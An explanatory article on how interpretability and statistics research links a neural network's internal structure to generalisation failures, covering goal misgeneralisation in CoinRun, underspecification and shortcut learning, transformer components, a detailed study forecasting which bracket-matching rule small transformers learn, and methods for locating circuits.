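# Explaining generalisation failures through a neural network's internal structure

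## The idea and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. A good score on those examples does not determine what the network will do with other kinds of input. Two networks with equal scores can behave differently on such inputs because they compute their answers in different ways. Researchers who study generalisation failures through internal structure look inside the network for parts or geometric properties that cause or signal these failures. They want to predict what a model will do in untested situations. Most of this work is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute, and some comes from statistics.

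### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program can generate as many new levels as needed. The agent, which is the network that controls the character, is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely.

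Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but on the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one over the other.

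The raw success rate understates the failure, because a character running right will often hit a coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's greater skill at staying alive could plausibly explain the whole difference.

"Go to the wall" is another wrong goal that fits, besides "go right", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. An agent of this type has two trained parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. One training run had thus produced different wrong rules in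 the actor and the critic, which nobody could have told from the training score.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This is an easy fix, but it works only if someone anticipates that the coin might move. Its success may also depend on the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that only approximately maximises average reward can still pursue the wrong goal.

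### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

Misgeneralisation occurs when a network performs well in training but, on new inputs, follows a different rule or goal from the intended one. Researchers call new inputs in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from that data, like the levels with moved coins.

Not every out-of-distribution failure is misgeneralisation in this sense. In slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues compare the agent that runs past the coin with one that lost its skill at the game when they changed the contrast of its view. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a similar pair of cases in a world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert. When they flipped the agent's view upside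 down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. The skilful failure did far more damage, because an agent that stands still collects no penalties.

Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formula. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent did. Write p_agt(τ) for the probability of that record averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had only memorised a route.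 Outside toy environments, it is hard to decide which goals to include in the average, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that covers any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They state that this requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one. So "go right" can correctly describe the CoinRun agent even if no part of its network stores anything like a destination. Finding out whether some part does requires examining the network itself.

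The definition also covers language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of arithmetic that required asking the user for the values of two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still generated a question about the value of 6.

For some time, it was unclear how orderly such behaviour is outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered them every pairing of 24 objects. They fitted a single score for each object on three quarters of the pairings, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest, although nothing in training had required such consistent preferences.

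### Why an ordinary test does not catch it

The CoinRun agent is a case of underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first shows this in a textbook epidemic model that has no neural network. In that model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only that rate. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart, and which pair a fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

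In neural networks, the unintended solution is often a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner of a picture, and moons in one of the other two corners. A network can sort the pictures by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned location, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes moved. In a real case, a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the hospital and rely on how common pneumonia was there.

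The usual safeguard is to test the network on a random part of the data held back from training. This detects a network that has memorised its examples, but it can't show whether the network learned the star's shape or its location, because every held-back picture comes from the same source and has its star in one of the same two corners. If two rules agree on everything a source produces, no sample from that source, however large, can show which one the network learned.

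D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, though, the runs differed by only 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which runs would do best on the altered ones.

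In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

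A network can also learn a shortcut because it improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse, and one would expect every training run to pick it up. With underspecification, a good and a bad solution score equally well, so looking inside the network can supply information that the score does not.

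*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and adds that a good out-of-distribution score may itself be an accident. Scale may narrow the range of solutions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that after an early phase of divergence, the predictions of larger models converged again across seeds, while those of smaller models never did. Convergence was most reliable for common words and function words, though agreement about common words is not much evidence about unusual inputs.

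Large commercial models also have this problem. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such errors to accidental correlations in the data used to turn a raw language model into an assistant, where a certain style of question may often have been paired with a certain style of reply. Rephrasing the prompts they found lowered the failure rate only slightly, which suggests that the failures did not depend mainly on exact wording. The cause is still an inference for Haiku, because the team could trace failures to specific training data only in Tülu 3, whose developers had published their data.

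A network's inductive bias is the sum of the influences that tip it towards one solution when the data permit several. These include the network's design, the training procedure and the order of the data. A convolutional network, a design that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used location to sort stars from moons. Such biases are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually followed shape. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that most current explanations of out-of-distribution failure are after-the-fact stories, such as "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut", and that the field needs theories that could have predicted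 the failure.

### The inside of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ for every input.

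Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods, describe a layer as two additions. If x is the vector at some token on entering the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The residual stream is a running total that each block reads from and adds its output to. The final state is therefore a sum of contributions, so a researcher can ask how much each part of the network added.

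The attention block moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, some of the weights determine how strongly one token draws on every other token, and the rest determine what information moves. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. Each neuron becomes active when the stream contains a certain pattern, and then adds its own vector to the stream.

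A component is any part of a network that a researcher singles out for study, whether a layer, a head, a neuron or a direction. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which some property varies, so that the further an activation reaches along it, the more of the property is present. Directions matter because networks represent more properties than they have neurons, which is called superposition, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and conclude that neurons, heads and layers are parts defined by a network's designers, not its natural units. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

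Three interventions recur in this research. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes in the output. Activation patching, as *MURANO* (2026) describes it, takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another, and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a typical recent example, uses such tools to study the attention heads with which language models track singular and plural entities. With all three, researchers change the network and observe the result, so they can get evidence about causes, but a careful test takes more steps than these definitions suggest.

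### Three meanings of "internal structure"

People in this field use the phrase "internal structure" for three rather different things.

In the most literal sense, a network's internal structure is the computation its components carry out, meaning which heads and neurons take part and what each passes on to the next. A researcher studying the CoinRun agent's structure in this sense would look for components that respond to the coin and check whether they influence the agent's moves.

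Another kind of internal structure is the shape of representations. Researchers collect the network's activations for many inputs and study them as a cloud of points. The cloud for all examples of one class, such as all pictures of dogs, is called an object manifold. It can be compact or spread out, and well separated from the manifolds of other classes or tangled up with them. These properties can be measured without knowing what the network's components do.

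Finally, the loss landscape is the surface formed by the training error, or loss, as a function of all the network's weights. Each possible network is a point on this surface, and training is a path downhill. The surface around a trained network may be steep or flat, and two networks may lie in the same basin or be separated by a ridge of higher loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is one measure of the surface's shape near a solution, and expresses how tightly the data constrain the weights there.

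Clouds and landscapes are well suited to providing markers, which are numbers that a researcher measures on in-distribution data and uses to forecast out-of-distribution behaviour. A circuit comes closer to an explanation but takes much more work to find.

Differences in computation, behaviour and position in the loss landscape can coincide, though nothing guarantees that they will. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on McCoy's 100 BERTs. On one group of test sentences, some copies did fairly well and used the grammar, while the others failed badly and used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. Sorting the copies by their basin in the loss landscape gives essentially the same two groups.

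### From data to structure to behaviour

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for taking this idea seriously. It addresses AI alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. It starts from the observation that modern alignment methods mostly work on the training data. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples or on human judgements of its answers. The data determine the loss landscape, which guides training. Training builds structure inside the model, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Developers control the data but understand little about how these steps lead to the behaviour they care about.

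There is some evidence for the early links. For example, small transformers first learn which word tends to follow which and only later learn longer and more abstract patterns, so regularities in the data affect the network in a certain order. For the last link, the paper relies on underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights reach the same low loss, though some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. It attributes differences in generalisation to these differences in algorithm and representation.

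Stated that way, the claim is almost bound to be true, since two networks that answer differently must compute something differently. People who make the claim also hope that the difference is compact enough for someone to find and measure before the failure happens, and this could turn out to be false.

The paper gives another reason why better data may not be enough. Even when the intended behaviour fits the data best, training can settle on a simpler behaviour that fits slightly worse, because under certain conditions simplicity outweighs a small loss in accuracy. Human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, so a crude approximation may well be much simpler than the values themselves.

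Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. One is that nobody needs such understanding, because machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of how structure relates to generalisation, and trial and error may sustain progress in alignment too. They reply with the history of steam power. Tinkering was enough at first, but as engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, people died, governments investigated, and safety came to require thermodynamics. They expect advanced AI to push the world similarly far from familiar conditions.

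This argument from analogy is only suggestive. Brown and Young's results also point to a middle way that the exchange leaves out. They built a model with only a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences among new objects from its training history, with good accuracy and without examining the network's internals. The model is a predictive theory, but not one of components or landscapes. So far it covers small agents in mazes with a couple of dozen objects, and it is unclear whether anything similar could work for a language model.

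The other objection is that understanding is out of reach, so effort should go into policy and guardrails around deployed systems. In response, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features at a time, which have found rich and interpretable structure in large language models. Larger models might even be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler shared representations. The paper closes with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who in 1926 called the interior of the stars seemingly the least accessible region of the universe but studied it anyway. It also concedes that the degree of understanding that safety requires may quite plausibly be intractable.

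That concession seems right, and the evidence from sparse autoencoders does not change that. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Finding interpretable features shows that parts of a model can be interpreted, but not yet that anyone can use them to predict what the model will do next. A narrower success would still be useful. Predicting whether one agent will run past a moved coin requires far less than a complete account of its network.

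## A complete small example: two rules for balanced brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues (2025) attempted a prediction of this narrower kind. They trained hundreds of small transformers on a task that two different rules solve perfectly. They then used each network's attention on ordinary data to predict which rule it would follow on a kind of input that was absent from its training. The task is simple enough to work by hand, and training all the networks took only about 25 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

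### The two rules

The input is a string of opening and closing brackets, and the network has to answer True or False. For a string of n symbols, write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) for the number of closing ones. The difference o(j) − c(j) is the depth at position j. The two rules are:

Equal-Count: True if o(n) = c(n)

Nested: True if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) − c(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n

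Nested is the ordinary idea of properly matched brackets. Its extra condition forbids closing a bracket that nobody has opened. Equal-Count ignores the order of the symbols and compares only the totals. Three short strings show how the rules relate:

| String | Depth after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False |
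| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False |

No string can be True under Nested and False under Equal-Count, because Nested includes the Equal-Count condition. Every string therefore has the same pair of labels as one of the three in the table.

Li and colleagues trained their networks only on strings like `(())` and `((()`, in equal numbers. The two rules give the same label to each of the 200,000 training strings. They then tested the networks only on strings like `))((`, where the rules always disagree. They scored the answers against Nested, so a network gets 100% for rejecting all the test strings and 0% for accepting them all. This choice is a convention, since the training data fits both rules.

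This design shows unusually clearly which rule a network's behaviour matches. A network that is perfect on ordinary strings and scores 100% on the test strings agrees with Nested on every kind of string, at least up to the maximum length of 40 symbols. If it scores 0% on the test strings instead, it agrees with Equal-Count over the same range. In CoinRun, by contrast, "go right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the first test, and separating them required specially built levels.

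### What 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, 90 each with one, two and three layers. The networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. They differed in their number of attention heads, their random starting weights and the random order of their training strings. They also differed in weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking all the weights, so that weights that don't improve the score tend to fade. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings held back from training.

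The networks behaved very differently on the test strings. Sixty-six (24%) scored exactly 0%, which is perfect Equal-Count behaviour. The scores had a smaller peak around 90%, which is close to Nested behaviour. Twenty-eight networks scored 90% or more, but only three rejected every test string.

The rule a network learned depended strongly on its number of layers. Of the 66 perfect Equal-Count networks, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer network learned Nested. Two-layer networks were the most likely to learn Nested, and only 2% of them leaned towards Equal-Count. Three-layer networks varied most. One-layer networks may fail to learn Nested because a token in a single layer can draw only on the brackets themselves. That is enough to compare totals, but checking that the depth never fell below zero requires computing the depth at each position and then combining the results, which seems to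 take a second layer.

Weight decay also influenced the outcome, while the number of heads made no significant difference. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, often moved the test score by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. All the LSTMs scored above 60% on the test strings, and none learned Equal-Count.

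Networks that settled on Nested often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, had already described this delay in language tasks and named it structural grokking. In their experiments, networks with an intermediate number of layers generalised best. Only one of the three internal measurements they compared also peaked at that number of layers. It measures how closely a tree-shaped computation can approximate what the network does. This links an internal property to generalisation across network designs, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to predict how each individual network would generalise.

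### A rule that shows up only on unfamiliar strings

When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to individual test strings, 18 one-layer networks formed a separate cluster. Their answers were nearly identical: True for strings that began with an opening bracket and False for strings that began with a closing one. These networks scored about 55% on the test strings, which on its own looks like guessing.

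The 55% figure follows from the make-up of the test set, which excludes properly nested strings. Of all strings with k opening and k closing brackets, half begin with a closing bracket and 1/(k + 1) are properly nested. The nested strings all begin with an opening bracket, so excluding them raises the share that begin with a closing bracket. With k = 10, a typical length here, that share is 0.5 / (1 − 1/11) = 0.55.

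No network used this first-symbol rule on ordinary strings. Properly nested strings all begin with an opening bracket, but so do about half of the random unbalanced ones, so the rule would get roughly a quarter of the ordinary strings wrong. These networks got at most 1% wrong, so they must contain another procedure that decides the ordinary strings and is overridden on the test strings.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "vestigial" circuit, which is useful early in training and becomes unnecessary once the network has found something better, but is never removed. The circuit makes no visible difference on familiar inputs but can determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

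Some evidence supports this explanation. Most one-layer networks appear to go through a first-symbol phase during training. The 18 networks that stayed in that phase all come from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, while every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up at Equal-Count. We would expect this pattern if weight decay gradually removes circuits that no longer help. But the explanation is still an inference from behaviour. Li and colleagues did not isolate a first-symbol circuit inside any network, and they could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints from each training run.

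### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined attention at the end-of-string token, which can draw on every bracket before it. They looked at how that attention divides between violation tokens and other brackets. A violation token is a bracket at which the depth is below zero. In `))((`, the first three brackets are violation tokens and the last is not.

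A hierarchical head is an attention head whose weights separate violation tokens from the others on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds. There are two types. A violation-detecting head concentrates on the violation tokens. A sign-matching head concentrates on whichever kind the last bracket belongs to, so it attends to violation tokens if the string ends below zero and to the others if not. For `))((`, a violation-detecting head would attend mainly to the first three brackets and a sign-matching head to the last one.

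Li and colleagues could find these heads without using any test strings, because the depth in random unbalanced strings often falls below zero somewhere. They found none in the first layer of any network, including one-layer networks, which fits the idea that an earlier layer has to work out the depths first.

### How good the forecast is

The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will follow Nested. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following Nested if it scored above 50% on the test strings. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 96% followed Nested, and 68% of all the networks that followed Nested had one.

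The misses probably occur because a network can follow Nested without a hierarchical head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that two-layer transformers can handle balanced brackets with many attention patterns that show no trace of the nesting. One of these is uniform attention, where each token draws equally on all the tokens before it. Suppose an opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1. The average over the first j symbols is then (o(j) − c(j))/j, which has the same sign as the depth. A first layer can therefore mark each violation, and a second layer can average the marks to detect whether there were any. Since such a network would have no hierarchical head, the absence of a head is much weaker evidence about the rule a network follows than its presence.

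A good forecast should also beat a guess based on the training settings alone. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out networks. The first was the hierarchical-head rule. The second was a statistical model fitted to five general features of a network's attention, such as the largest weight and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string. The third used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen non-Nested one, so 0.5 is chance.

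| Predictor | Networks held back at random | All networks with one combination of layers and weight decay held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention features | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings are available for comparison, the settings are a better guide than the internal measurements. This is partly because a third of the networks in the pool have only one layer, and these never have a hierarchical head or follow Nested, which makes the random split easy. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, the settings are almost useless, while the internal measurements keep some of their value. This second case seems closer to practice, since a developer with a new model has usually not trained dozens of others in the same way. But a score of 0.73 still means ranking about one pair in four in the wrong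 order.

Li and colleagues also compared networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every multi-layer combination that produced a mixture of outcomes, networks without a hierarchical head did clearly worse on the test strings, with a median score at or below the bottom quartile of the networks with one.

The five attention features are defined without reference to nesting, yet they did slightly better than the heads. So making the forecast did not strictly require understanding the task. The advantage of the heads is that a person can see why they might matter.

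### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the Nested rule. They forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any tracking of violations and leaves everything else in place.

For this test, they classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. Heads classified this way also predict Nested well. Of the flagged networks, 94% follow it, though only 53% of the networks that follow it are flagged. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if these heads help carry out the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting them, so those heads had been suppressing the rule that their presence predicts.

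The ablation changed all the heads at once, so something else in those networks could have caused the result. Li and colleagues repeated the test one head at a time, and also replaced each head's attention with its average pattern instead of an even spread. The results were consistent with the first test, although single heads had smaller effects.

However, when the team classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as they did for the forecast, ablation tended to lower the test score for both types. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ordinary strings concentrate instead on violation tokens in the test strings. So the heads that suppress Nested are not quite the same as the heads used for the forecast, and it would be too strong to say that the forecast relies on components that oppose the predicted behaviour.

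A head can predict that a network will follow Nested even though the head's own output works against that rule, perhaps because the head is a sign of an earlier computation that Nested also needs. The head can single out violation tokens only if the network has already computed where they are, and a network that has done so has most of what Nested requires. Li and colleagues' own conjectures are that sign-matching heads are by-products of learning Nested, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The team rejects the idea that they are leftover circuits, because weight decay makes these heads more common.

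On ordinary strings, the same ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, the effects on ordinary strings and on test strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. They have not shown that such backups exist. Either way, a researcher who ablates a component on ordinary data and sees no change cannot conclude that the component is irrelevant out of distribution.

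Other bracket networks depend heavily on a particular attention pattern. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, because the closing bracket must match its type. On the harder versions of the task, blocking the single attention link to that bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Sharma and colleagues could also read the nesting depth from the network's activations, but removing the directions that encoded it made almost no difference.

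The contrast with Li and colleagues' heads may come from the difference in tasks. With one type of bracket, averages are enough to solve the problem. With 20 types, the network must also work out which type comes next, and looking up the matching bracket is a direct way to do so. Other ways exist, because the proof in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* also covers brackets of several types. The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained depended on the link because of the solution they had learned, and other networks could solve the same task differently. In both studies, though, researchers identified a pattern that tracked the task's structure and then found that the network did not need it for the answer. Li and colleagues think forecasting behaviour is worthwhile even without a causal account, although researchers in the field usually ask for one.

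### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast on a language task, using the training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

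For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does". They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in training include only sentences on which the rules agree. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy on such sentences was the same for every random seed, while accuracy on sentences where the rules differ varied widely. Some networks alternated between the rules during training, so the rule they ended up with depended partly on when training stopped.

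The replication used 79 transformers with six layers and about 19 million weights each. They differed essentially only in their random seeds, so the training settings could not predict any differences between them. All were perfect on ordinary sentences. As a marker, Li and colleagues used an attention head in the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. A head qualified if it put more than 0.2 of its attention on that auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences.

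Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and 76% of these followed the hierarchical rule on the separating sentences. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 85% had the head. This works out to about 45 of the 59 networks with the head following the rule, against about 8 of the 20 without it. That is a real difference, but always guessing "hierarchical" would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for guessing from the heads.

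It is also unclear what this head detects. In ordinary sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that detects only the first auxiliary would qualify just as well. This may be why the marker is less reliable here than in the bracket task.

Ablating these heads changed the average score on the separating sentences by less than one percentage point, and the networks still scored perfectly on ordinary ones, so these heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule noticeably. Li and colleagues therefore treat the sign-matching heads as proof that a predictive component can oppose the behaviour it predicts, but not as evidence of a general pattern.

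The question task also provides more direct evidence that a network can retain an old rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes a partly trained network that got only 30% of the separating sentences right. A search through its 48 attention heads found a subset that scored 100% when all the other heads were switched off. A different subset scored 0% on the separating sentences but was still perfect on ordinary ones, as the linear rule would be. Both subsets could still be found for most of training, even as the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule.

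The search failed on untrained networks, so it had not created the rules. It also found no linear subset in a network whose training data included 10,000 extra sentences that only the hierarchical rule fits. These results make the leftover-circuit explanation for the first-symbol networks more believable, although they come from a different task and much larger networks. The method is less useful for forecasting, because the search for each subset used 100 of the sentences that separate the two rules.

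### What the method requires

Li and colleagues knew the two competing rules before they started, and they looked for heads that track violations because Nested depends on violations. Even so, some networks followed a third rule, based on the first symbol, which the team discovered only because it gave different answers from the other two on some test strings. Nobody has a list of all the rules that fit a large language model's training data, and it is hard to know what to look for inside a network without at least a guess at the alternatives.

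The forecast also relies on a population of models. The connection between hierarchical heads and Nested is a statistical regularity among 180 networks whose answers to the test strings the team had already collected. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a circuit-based score and out-of-distribution accuracy across 48 image classifiers. Small networks are easy to train in large numbers, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, even retrained bracket networks on altered data to change how many learned each rule. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier model for this purpose. A regularity found in small models might carry over to large ones, but Li and colleagues expect single heads to play a less isolated role as models grow, which would make a marker based on one head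 less dependable.

Finally, researchers have to build a test set on which the rules disagree. If that test set suits the model of interest, running the model on it is simpler than forecasting the result. The forecast is useful when researchers can run the test on some models but not on the one they care about, or when they can build inputs that separate the rules in a simplified task but do not know the equivalent inputs for the real one.

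## Locating the parts that carry a wrong goal or a shortcut

The attention heads in the bracket networks helped predict a rule, but many of them did not carry it out. To find the parts that do, researchers change components and check whether the behaviour changes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for an agent that sometimes ignores its reward. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did it for a classifier that used gender to judge people's professions. These are early results, but they are good tests of how well the method works because both teams knew the failure in advance and tried to redirect or undo it.

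### The procedure and where it goes wrong

The search starts with inputs for which the intended rule and the suspected one call for different behaviour, ideally in pairs that differ in a single respect. For a maze agent, a pair could be the same maze with the cheese in two places. Moving the cheese should change the agent's route if it follows the cheese, but not if it heads for a fixed corner. If the two mazes also differ in another way, such as their walls, components that respond to walls will look important. Control pairs that differ only in their walls expose this mistake, because the same components will have similar effects there.

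Researchers then choose a unit of analysis. A whole layer can be too coarse because it contributes to many behaviours, so removing it damages some that are unrelated to the failure. A single number can be too fine because a rule may be spread over thousands of them, none of which has a measurable effect alone.

The next step is to rank the components by their effect. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability that a language model assigns to "are" minus the log probability it assigns to "is". For a component a,

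effect(a) = m("The teacher", with a set to its value on "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

This is activation patching expressed as a number. It takes a separate run for every component, which is too slow for large numbers of them, so researchers usually estimate it:

effect(a) ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (change in a)

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components at once. The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly between the two inputs. Marks and colleagues compared it with exact values and found it accurate for most components but too low for some in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. Even an exact ranking can miss a component if a backup component takes over when it is removed, as may have happened in the bracket networks.

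Ranking yields only candidates, which researchers then test together. They ablate everything outside the candidate circuit C and compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance. Researchers also ablate only the circuit. If the model still performs well, it has another route to the answer. The results also depend on what value replaces an ablated component. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that setting components to zero may produce activations unlike any that normally occur, so some of the damage may come from those abnormal activations. Replacing a component with its average value disturbs the model less.

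A circuit can be easy to read and still have low faithfulness. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues kept only 86 nodes so that they could label each one by hand. The resulting diagram shows a sensible algorithm, in which the model detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and carries that information past the end of the clause, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

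If adding a steering vector changes a network's behaviour, the network can respond to that vector, but it may never produce anything similar in normal operation.

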